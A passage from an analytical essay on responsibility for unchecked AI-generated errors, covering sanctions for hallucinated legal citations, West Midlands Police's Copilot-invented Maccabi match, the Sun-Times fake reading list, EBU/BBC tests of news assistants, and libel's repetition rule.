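Rule 11 is not a perfect fit for *Lacey*, because Lacey's brief concerned *discovery*, the exchange of evidence before trial. The rule exempts discovery motions, as the text reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 11* shows. Wilner also cited Rule 37, which deals with discovery disputes, and the court's inherent powers. Those powers don't depend on a signature, which helps explain how he could sanction K&L Gates.

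For every kind of filing, professional conduct rules require lawyers to be competent, be candid with the court and supervise the people who work for them. A speaker at a legal technology conference, quoted by the ABA Journal, took this to mean that lawyers must verify every piece of information they submit. The American Bar Association is a little less strict, advising that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. But lawyers still need to check the output of a well-known tool. In a case involving CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

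### Is it reasonable to trust a co-counsel?

Lawyers on a large case divide the work, and clients would object to paying two firms to read every case twice. The K&L Gates associate knew from experience that Ellis George did careful work, and Hardwig thinks this kind of evidence makes trust rational. The law also gives this defence some support, since the official notes to the 1983 version of Rule 11 list dependence on "forwarding counsel or another member of the bar" among the factors for judging whether an inquiry was reasonable.

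The defence would be stronger if K&L Gates had received a finished brief, or if Copeland had told its lawyers he had checked the citations. He sent an outline, and Ellis George later pointed out that he had described it as "not intended to be a guide". Dividing the work saves money only if somebody does each part, and one email asking who would check the citations would have shown that nobody had taken on that task.

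The check would also have been cheap. If each of the 27 citations takes five minutes to look up and a lawyer's time costs $600 an hour, the whole check costs $1,350. That is worth spending if the chance that the check will avert a $31,100 sanction is above about 4%, or about 9% for a firm that expects the other firm to pay half. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the damage to the client's case and the firms' reputations, which would make checking worthwhile at even lower odds.

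The defence was very weak after Wilner's email, because a judge's failure to find two authorities is a clear warning to a lawyer. US securities law sometimes allows people to rely on an expert's statement until they have reason to doubt it, but even a rule like that would not have excused the revised brief.

England's High Court made a similar distinction in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Haringey Law Centre, a small charity, had relied on a barrister who cited five cases that did not exist, and it had never routinely checked barristers' citations. The judges referred the solicitor who ran the centre to his regulator, asking it to look in particular at his inadequate response when the other side queried the cases and at what he had done to satisfy himself that the barrister was competent. They found that a paralegal who had followed the solicitor's instructions was entirely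 blameless. But they did not approve of the centre's original trust in the barrister, and said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did it, just as they must check a trainee's work.

Naming a person to do the checking helps, but that person can still miss errors. Riley (2026), in *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination*, reports that an AI tool inserted a false citation while merging drafts of a brief in a case against Amazon. The firm, Boies Schiller, had assigned an associate to check the citations, and the associate missed it.

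Other lawyers have made K&L Gates' argument with less justification. Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* found that lawyers' most common excuse was that they didn't know anyone had used AI to draft the filing. Lawyers who give this excuse tend to blame a subordinate, and some blame the client.

### Al-Haroun: research by the client

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, filed a witness statement containing legal research that Al-Haroun had done himself, partly with public AI tools. Al-Haroun's own statement relied on the same kind of material. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not support the points made. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

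The High Court of Justice considered this case together with *Ayinde* and called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research. Clients often know the facts of a dispute better than their lawyers, so a lawyer has to take some of what they say on trust. This reason for trust does not apply to case law, which the lawyer is better placed to check.

The judges accepted that Hussain had not realised the cases were fake. Negligence is not enough for contempt of court, so they referred him to his regulator. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application without pointing out the fakes. The judges did not refer the barrister, partly because he had not put the material before the court. Someone who only reads a false claim may bear less responsibility than the person who files it, even if both had the same chance to notice it was false.

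### LeDoux: research under an expert's name

In *LeDoux v. Outliers* (spelled *LeDouxx* in some reports), a nurse named JoAnn LeDoux lost her case because of false citations. She had claimed that the Army court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. In February 2026 her lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). In July the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, sanctioned the lawyer over dozens of inaccurate citations. *Federal Court* (2026), published on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, concludes that not understanding the technology is no excuse.

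The lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the reports of LeDoux's expert witnesses, and that two AI tools had produced the false citations. The experts apparently did not check the citations. Lawyers normally rely on experts for knowledge they lack, but here material from the lawyer's side reached the court under an expert's name, which made it look like independent evidence.

On 18 August 2026, the court excluded an expert's report that cited non-existent academic articles. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*, the judge found the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. Without the report, LeDoux lacked enough evidence to go to trial, so the judge dismissed her claims permanently. The lawyer's fine was $3,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes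 Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026).

The judge's reasoning is easy to follow, because an expert can't have based an opinion on articles that don't exist. But the expert might have reached the same opinion from real evidence, and the client was harmed much more than the people who failed to check. She might be able to sue her lawyer for negligence, though she would probably have to show that she could have won the original case.

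### Do sanctions deter?

Wilner thought that lawyers would "undoubtedly" stop filing fake law if it lost their clients a motion or a case. The best available evidence on this is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, which listed 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore misses any false citation that nobody noticed, and it does not show what share of AI-assisted filings contain one. Vaquill analysed the database's 1,492 US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' entries that gave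 a sum of money, the median was $3,000, about a tenth of what the firms paid in *Lacey*.

In 2023, a New York judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the story became famous. US entries involving lawyers still rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But far more lawyers were using AI by then, and judges had learned to look for its mistakes, so the numbers might have risen even faster without the fines.

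The worldwide count has recently started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. That doesn't prove that sanctions work either. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. The fourth-quarter count of 117 by 23 November is incomplete, because the quarter was not over and some decisions reach the database late. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before October.

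Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. Somebody has to read the source to notice these, as with the real article that Deloitte misused, so the database could shrink while the number of false claims stays the same.

To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to know how many filings used AI and compare courts that punish false citations heavily with similar courts that don't. But individual cases show that sanctions and training don't deter everyone. Charlotin records a lawyer fined $6,000 in December 2025 who had already been sanctioned in another case and claimed to have taken a course on generative AI.

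Punishment is also far from certain. Langham (2026) counted 668 US cases in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Of these, 58 led to a monetary sanction, although some of the others may still have been pending. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, even though one judge wanted a sanction.

Courts often go easier on lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for false citations and evasive answers. It indicated that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more candid (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). This leniency encourages lawyers to correct false statements of law before a judge relies on them, but it also makes skipping the check less risky for a lawyer who plans to apologise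 if caught.

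## The invented football match in a West Midlands Police report

Unlike a court filing, a police report to a council's advisers has no opposing lawyer to check it for mistakes. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group a report stating that the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv had played West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The claim was false and came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that an employee had used to search for information.

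The report was about a real match, between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The group had barred Maccabi's fans, and the Prime Minister had publicly called this the wrong decision. The group made its decision before it received the report, so the AI error in the report did not cause the ban.

### What the group knew when it decided

A safety advisory group brings together the local council, the police, the event's organiser and other bodies. Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible for the ban, because it issues the stadium's safety certificate. But the police were the main influence on the decision, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the Home Office.

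The police originally planned for away fans to attend. In early September they received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. On 1 October they held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Some Maccabi fans had caused disorder there, and some local people had responded with antisemitic violence. The force's view of those events tipped it towards a ban.

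Officers briefed the group orally on 7 and 16 October, and the group decided on the ban at the second meeting. Cooke (2026), then head of the police inspectorate, reviewed recordings of both briefings for a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. Cooke found that the first briefing was materially accurate apart from a discrepancy about burned flags, and that the second did not include the false claims the force made in writing. The invented match appeared only in a written report for a further meeting on 24 October, which followed heavy public criticism of the ban.

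The group's chair called that meeting "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the report could still have affected whether the ban stayed in place. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), a watchdog, says the report "underpinned" the ban, but that can be true only of the decision to keep it.

### Seven other errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and the match was probably the least important of them.

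| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Over 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
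| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

People can make errors like these without a language model. The Dutch commanders recalled mentioning 5,000 officers during the video call, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The number was real but attached to the wrong event, like the experimental results in *Beyond fabrication*. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, later called this a "professional assumption".

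The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, though it does not identify them all. Some of these claims were in a letter that the force's gold commander, who was in charge of strategy for the match, sent to the group's chair on 10 October. They had a better chance of influencing the ban than the invented match did, because the chair received them six days before the decision.

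All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans, look worse. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. That figure is only a rough guide because Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies. Still, the pattern fits his conclusion that the force suffered from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe. Confirmation bias would also help explain why nobody caught the errors, since people are less likely to check a claim they expect to be true.

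### Would the fans have been allowed in without the invented match?

The invented match almost certainly didn't cause the ban on the fans, because the group had barred them eight days before it received the report. Without the match, the group would probably still have kept the ban on 24 October. The sentence about West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, doesn't allege any trouble at the match, and the police had based their case on Amsterdam and the likelihood of protests.

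It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had used Copilot. On 8 October, two days before the letter containing AI material, the gold commander recommended that the group review whether away fans should attend. The same day, the national football policing unit told the Home Office it suspected that a ban would be the final outcome. The force therefore seems to have been close to its conclusion before it sent the group any of Copilot's claims. But Cooke points out that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose to recommend a ban, and neither he nor the MPs give a date for the Copilot searches. Real intelligence about danger to the visiting fans would also have remained a reason for caution.

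The invented match mattered more afterwards than the exaggerated account of a riot, which the force could defend as one interpretation of confused events. Nobody could defend a match that never took place, and it also led the chief constable to give Parliament incorrect evidence about AI.

### Why the group deferred to the police

Cooke thought the force had presented its case so emphatically that the group had "little or no option" but to accept it. An unusually large number of police officers, some of them senior, attended the meetings. The MPs were more critical of the group. They accepted that its members would not have wanted to second-guess the police, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

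Each view fits part of the evidence. Members of the group couldn't test secret intelligence about people in Birmingham arming themselves. They also couldn't check what the Dutch commanders had said on the video call, because nobody recorded it and the officer who took notes had thrown them away after turning them into an email. But anyone could have looked up whether West Ham had played Maccabi, or read the Dutch justice inspectorate's May 2025 report on Amsterdam.

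The police report mixed claims from secret sources with claims that anyone could easily have checked. A reader who knew that some of it came from secret sources had a reason not to question the rest. Cooke found that some of the information had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation had no part in preparing the report. The group trusted the police to assess intelligence professionally, but the police had not done this for some of the claims in the report.

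Unlike a bank's client or a newspaper reader, the group also had a formal reason to defer. Its job was to gather expert advice on safety, and the police were its experts on disorder. A council official who followed their advice could point to the police recommendation if the ban proved unjustified, but would have faced awkward questions after rejecting it if somebody had been hurt.

The chair did ask for better evidence, telling the police on 9 October that there had been "challenge" to the proposed ban and requesting a "slightly more clear rationale". Before the meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Both requests went to the force itself, which responded with the two documents that contained the false claims. The MPs concluded that the group had given the police an opportunity to "further harden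 their evidence". Asking a source to justify a recommendation is useful, but it isn't verification, because a source that has already made up its mind may just look for more material to support its view.

Other public bodies also left the matter to someone else. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who holds the force to account, told the MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police" and that accountability lay with the group. The Home Secretary said she "couldn't override" the police risk assessment, because ministers do not direct police operations. The group was relying on the police. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, except that here everyone could cite a rule or principle for leaving the judgement to another body.

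At a hearing on 1 December, Foster quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted the force's account, but said he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. His inquiries were continuing, but he already had enough evidence to doubt the intelligence.

The most effective outside check in the autumn came from The Sunday Times, which obtained a leaked police document, apparently the written report, and asked the Dutch police about it. The Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account.

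### How the chief constable came to deny using AI

Guildford told the MPs on 1 December 2025 that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", and he denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot. He apologised and said his earlier answer was an "honestly held" belief based on advice he had received.

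The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford, the chief constable, had not misled it intentionally. It saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and that nobody had initially told him or Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable, about it. But people within the force had disclosed it internally by 6 January, so some of the force knew the correct answer when Guildford was giving Parliament the wrong one.

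Somebody knew where the claim came from, but the report did not show it, and each more senior person who handled the sentence depended on others to volunteer its origin. An employee who has used a tool without permission has a motive to keep quiet. The report's author and the chief constable would both have known what they needed to know if the sentence had carried a short note such as "from Copilot, not checked". Keeping such a note attached need not take elaborate technology when the document stays in one building.

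By January Guildford was himself passing on what he had been told. He had "a note" about the use of AI and believed that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. But the Google explanation was easy to test. If an ordinary web search had found the match, a web page should have mentioned it, and Guildford could have asked to see that page. The MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

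Guildford did not know where the claims came from, and this also affected how he treated the Dutch police. In December he defended what his officer had documented from the video call and indicated that politicians had pressured the Dutch police to change their story. But the written report combined the call with several other sources, including Copilot, so Guildford may have suspected the Dutch police of retracting statements they had never made. The Dutch police did confirm one remark that the force relied on, that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, but explained that they had meant the disorder on both sides.

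The force also lost track of sources when AI was not involved. A representative of the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, had warned officers that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jewish community. The force still told the group that local Jewish groups had raised concerns about the match. O'Hara then told the MPs that members of the local Jewish community had supported the ban, a statement he later apologised for.

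The inspectorate discovered Copilot's role because it could question people below the chief constable. Guildford had told Cooke that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination". The MPs had questioned the force's leaders twice in public without learning this.

### Who has been blamed

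Cooke mostly blamed the force as an organisation. He found that it had exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the disorder, failed to validate its intelligence properly and kept poor records. He attributed its unbalanced public statements to carelessness, and found no evidence that antisemitism or political interference had influenced individual officers. The MPs agreed about the confirmation bias and added that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". They also criticised the group for not challenging the police, although they accepted that such groups are not equipped to do so in politically charged cases. They were less sure than Cooke about political pressure, and could not rule out that it had played a part in the ban.

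Guildford announced his retirement within days of Cooke's letter. The Independent reported that the Home Secretary had called the letter "devastating", and the opposition's home affairs spokesman wanted Guildford to face gross misconduct proceedings. The MPs thought it right that he had gone. He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

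After Guildford retired, the IOPC opened an investigation on its own initiative on 19 January 2026. The New Arab reported that the force also referred a senior officer and a staff member to the IOPC over the use of AI tools. By 26 August, the watchdog had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and told five people that it was investigating their conduct. Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member were under investigation for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The IOPC stressed that it had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

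The allegations are specific to each person's job. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The senior officer who led the writing allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford, the chief constable, may have failed to ensure that anyone scrutinised it properly. So far the most visible consequences have fallen on Guildford, perhaps because he had repeatedly vouched for the report in public. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would instead lead us to expect most of the blame to fall on the person who typed the query.

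### New rules on AI

West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report, covered in the same article, recommended that the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, update its intelligence guidance to cover AI. Chief constables would have to apply "robust quality assurance" to any intelligence product or risk assessment that AI helped to produce. The inspectorate also wanted new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026. This would require members to declare any use of AI tools and a person to verify all AI-generated material.

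These rules would help when an employee uses Copilot openly. They would help less in a case like Birmingham, where the use was unauthorised and the people presenting the report might honestly have declared that it involved no AI. A ban could make staff more reluctant to admit using it. Extra checks on AI-assisted reports also depend on someone knowing which reports those are, and they would have missed the error about the 5,000 officers from Paris if a person made that mistake. Requiring a source for every factual claim, whether it came from a person or an AI, would have covered both errors.

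The MPs' recommendations deal more directly with deference. They asked the government to consider whether advisory groups need more guidance on how far to challenge the evidence they receive, and whether someone else should review decisions with wider political consequences. They also wanted elected politicians removed from the groups, because councillors who had campaigned against the match had sat on Birmingham's group. Challenging more evidence would take time, and most groups deal with events where the police have little reason to exaggerate. But in the exceptional cases where a group is considering barring a club's supporters, it could first have one member who doesn't work for the police look up the public facts in the police report, which would take little time.

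## News under a trusted name: syndicated supplements and AI summaries

The Sunday Times exposed errors in the police report on Maccabi's fans by asking the Dutch police about it. Readers expect that sort of checking from a newspaper, but newspapers also print material that none of their journalists have read. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list recommending novels that don't exist.

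The list was part of "Heat Index", a supplement of about 60 pages on things to do in summer. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* broke the story. The list credited real novelists with invented books, including *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, supposedly about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious. More than half of the books were fake, according to *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025). The last five were real, but CBS News noted that none was new.

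Other pages had similar problems. An article on hammocks quoted a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado. 404 Media could find only one person of that name on the university's website, a student who had graduated (quoted in Miller, 2025, *Sun-Times in AI flap*).

### Who was supposed to check the list

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, had put the supplement together in February for King Features, a company that sells comics, columns and other features to newspapers. He told 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the results, but hadn't this time.

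King Features said it had a strict policy against creating content with AI and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. But an editor has to read the copy to catch violations, and Bauder reports that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work.

The Sun-Times had no editor working on the supplement either. Its circulation department had arranged to buy it to save money. A spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed it, because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" at King Features. The Inquirer's publisher said its newsroom wasn't involved in producing such features, and that the paper had used King Features for more than 40 years.

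King Features had served the Inquirer reliably for forty years, which was a good reason to trust it. But much of what the newspaper had bought was comics and puzzles, which contain few facts to get wrong. The record was therefore much stronger evidence that King Features could deliver on time than that anyone there checked factual articles.

Readers had even less information to judge by. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) describes how the cover in Chicago carried only the Sun-Times name. The Inquirer put its own name on its version, and the reading list had no byline. The newspapers that referred to EY's loyalty report at least named EY, but readers of "Heat Index" could not tell from the cover that an outside company had supplied the supplement.

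A book blogger noticed the fake titles and posted a photograph of the list on 19 May, four days after the Inquirer printed it. Anyone at either newspaper could have discovered the fakes by searching for a few of the titles.

Buscaglia accepted the blame "100 percent", and King Features stopped working with him. He seems to have been under pressure to produce a lot. He told The Atlantic that people who wanted so much content knew he could not write "48 stories" (quoted in Miller, 2025, *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco*). His position partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although he had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did.

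The Sun-Times also attracted a lot of criticism. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of its owner, wrote that the paper had become "the poster child" for what could go wrong with AI. King Features sold the supplement as a finished product, so it was arguably best placed to have the text edited, but 404 Media named only the Sun-Times in its first headline and identified King Features in a second article.

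### What the newspapers changed

The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for the issue. On 29 May, Bell published a long apology that listed five human mistakes, including her own quick approval of the deal. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that licensed material must now state where it comes from and must not look like the newsroom's own work, and that a new standards team must review it with editors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's editor said in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) that the paper was looking for ways to improve vetting. King Features declined to answer Ragan's questions about its AI policy.

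A label would have told readers whom to hold responsible, but the fake books would still have been on the list. Review could have removed them, and EU law exempts certain AI-written text from labelling if an organisation reviews it and takes editorial responsibility. But "Heat Index" promised 303 summer tips, and paying someone to check them all would have used up much of what the Sun-Times saved by buying the supplement. An editor with only an hour could skip tips such as flying a kite and look up the named books, experts and studies.

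Bell's apology itself needed a correction, because she had named the wrong comics when describing what the Sun-Times buys from King Features.

### Errors that AI assistants credit to broadcasters

The Sun-Times chose to put its name on "Heat Index" and could have read it first. A news organisation can't read an error first when someone else's AI product puts the organisation's name on it. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software summarised BBC News alerts and displayed, under the BBC's logo, a summary containing the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering a health insurance executive in New York, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended its summaries of news alerts in January 2025.

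Later that year, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants handle news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their audiences had asked these questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible. Some added questions about local news, which brought the total to about 3,000 answers.

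Journalists from the broadcasters then rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a "significant" issue as one that could materially mislead the user. The journalists evaluated 2,709 answers to the shared questions, and 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), ahead of accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

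| Assistant (free version, May–June 2025) | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the average a good deal. For the other three assistants together, the proportion with a significant issue was about 34%.

Many of the sourcing problems involved a broadcaster's name. One Gemini answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC included the claim that "CBC News reports highlight" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires, but none of the five sources listed was from CBC. Another answer was introduced as "drawn from NPR sources", but none of its 11 listed sources was from NPR, the American public radio network. The journalists found incorrect or unverifiable claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4%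 of any other assistant's.

Some links led to real material that the assistants had misused. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. For the number of countries in NATO, Copilot cited a CBC article that was accurate when published in 2023, but Sweden had joined since, so a reader who opened the article would have found the same outdated number. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that "according to" the site he had not.

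### What the 45% figure measures

The study probably overstates how often an ordinary user would see a broadcaster wrongly credited. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that Gemini may have named broadcasters because the questions asked it to use them as sources. Someone who simply asks how the fires started doesn't make that request.

The journalists were also judging how assistants had treated their own employers' work. They know that work better than outsiders do, but their employers want AI companies to give broadcasters more control over their content. Some journalists may also have been stricter than others. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that journalists at DW, the German international broadcaster, found notable flaws in 53% of answers, while the BBC's found significant issues in 37%, though some of this gap may come from real differences between the answers.

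The assistants were already improving. In an earlier BBC-only round, 51% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the new study. The newer figures are for free products from mid-2025, and AI companies have since replaced the models behind them.

The EBU wanted to repeat the research regularly, but it was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other organisations have run newer tests, with somewhat better results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

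The fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many accurate answers, but also some that were outdated and others that applied one UK nation's rules to the whole country. The chatbots also credited their sources inconsistently. Neither test repeated the EBU's method, so neither can show how much the EBU's 45% figure has fallen.

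### Whom readers blame

More people are exposed to these errors than in 2025. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people it surveyed use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier (cited in Advanced Television). In Britain, one in five people use AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey (cited in Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults for the BBC about errors in AI summaries. The BBC reported that 35% "instinctively agree the news source should be held responsible" when news produced by AI contains mistakes (quoted in Ponsford, 2025, *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*). According to the EBU and BBC report, 42% would trust the original source less if an AI news summary contained errors.

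Respondents were less critical of news organisations in other answers. Only 23% said that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name when AI summarisation had caused the error. More people wanted AI providers to ensure accuracy (36%) or the government or regulators to set and enforce rules (31%). The word "instinctively" also suggests a first reaction, which people might revise if they learned how the error arose. People who say they would trust a broadcaster less might not change their habits after seeing a real mistake.

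It isn't foolish to trust the source a little less. A reader who finds a mistake in an answer credited to the BBC can't immediately tell whether the BBC made it or the assistant did. Suppose that 1% of BBC articles contain a serious error, and that an assistant introduces one into 20% of its summaries of correct articles. The chance that a given error came from the BBC is then

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 5%

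Suppose the BBC gets 1% of its articles wrong, and a reader finds a mistake in an AI summary of a BBC article. If assistants distort 20% of the articles they summarise, the chance that the BBC made the mistake is about 5%. A reader who believes that assistants distort only one article in a thousand would put that chance at about 91%. The 1% is invented and the 20% is only borrowed from one study's rate of significant accuracy problems, but the arithmetic shows why trust in AI can damage trust in broadcasters. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. If one of them noticed a mistake in a summary of a BBC article, they would naturally conclude that the BBC got it wrong.

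A broadcaster's name may also make AI answers more believable. In an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a publishers' trade body, more than 90% said they trust an AI answer that cites a source they completely trust, compared with around 25% for a source they feel neutral about and 10% for one they completely distrust (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). Publishers have an interest in this result because it helps them argue for payment. It is also only a correlation, and some people may be readier than others to trust both newspapers and chatbots. But if the effect is real, a false "according to CBC News" makes an error more persuasive to people who trust CBC.

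The broadcaster is responsible in few of the senses that apply to the Sun-Times. It didn't cause the error unless its own article was wrong, and it couldn't have checked an answer it never saw. It can complain afterwards, as the BBC did to Apple. The BBC's complaint worked partly because the same false alert appeared on many phones and people took screenshots. An assistant may give each user a different answer, so a broadcaster will never hear about most of the mistakes attributed to it.

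### Repeating a libel

A false claim that a novel exists does little harm to anyone's reputation. When a published falsehood does damage someone's reputation, libel law determines who has to pay. Under the *repetition rule*, anyone who repeats a libel is liable as if they had said it first. A newspaper that prints "according to a neighbour, Smith is a thief" can't defend itself by proving that the neighbour said so. The rule makes some sense, because the newspaper may have a hundred thousand readers, while the neighbour told only a few friends.

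Naming the source of a defamatory claim used to give more protection to people who repeated it. In the early 1800s, people who repeated a spoken slander could escape liability if they named its author as they did so, because the victim then had somebody to sue. In 1811, a Pennsylvania judge considered a newspaper that had reprinted an attack on a rival editor. In his remarks to the jury, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* (2025), he suggested the same excuse for newspapers that reprinted a libel innocently and gave their true source. He also set out the objection that an editor could plant a story in an obscure paper and then safely reprint it.

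News agencies sent the same story to many newspapers by wire, which made the repetition rule much more dangerous for publishers. In the nineteenth century, hundreds of American papers printed an agency's false story that a businessman called Tyndale Palmer had sold a light bulb patent in Brazil and kept most of the money. Palmer became notorious among publishers for suing them. Each paper had relied on the agency, and few could have checked a sale in Rio de Janeiro.

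### The wire service defence

In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), Florida's Supreme Court gave newspapers a way out. A paper had printed an agency story that falsely named Layne as indicted with a congressman for breaking the liquor laws. The court held that merely reprinting an apparently authentic story from a "generally recognized reliable source of daily news" was not libel unless the paper had been careless or reckless. This became the *wire service defence*. According to Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, it generally applies if the publisher:

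1. reprints a news item from a reputable agency;
2. does not know that it is false;
3. has no reason to doubt it from the item itself; and
4. does not substantially alter it.

Not every US state recognises the defence. It is separate from the protection that many courts give to neutral reports of accusations by reputable public figures. Buell argues in *Start Spreading the News* that this protection should cover disreputable sources too.

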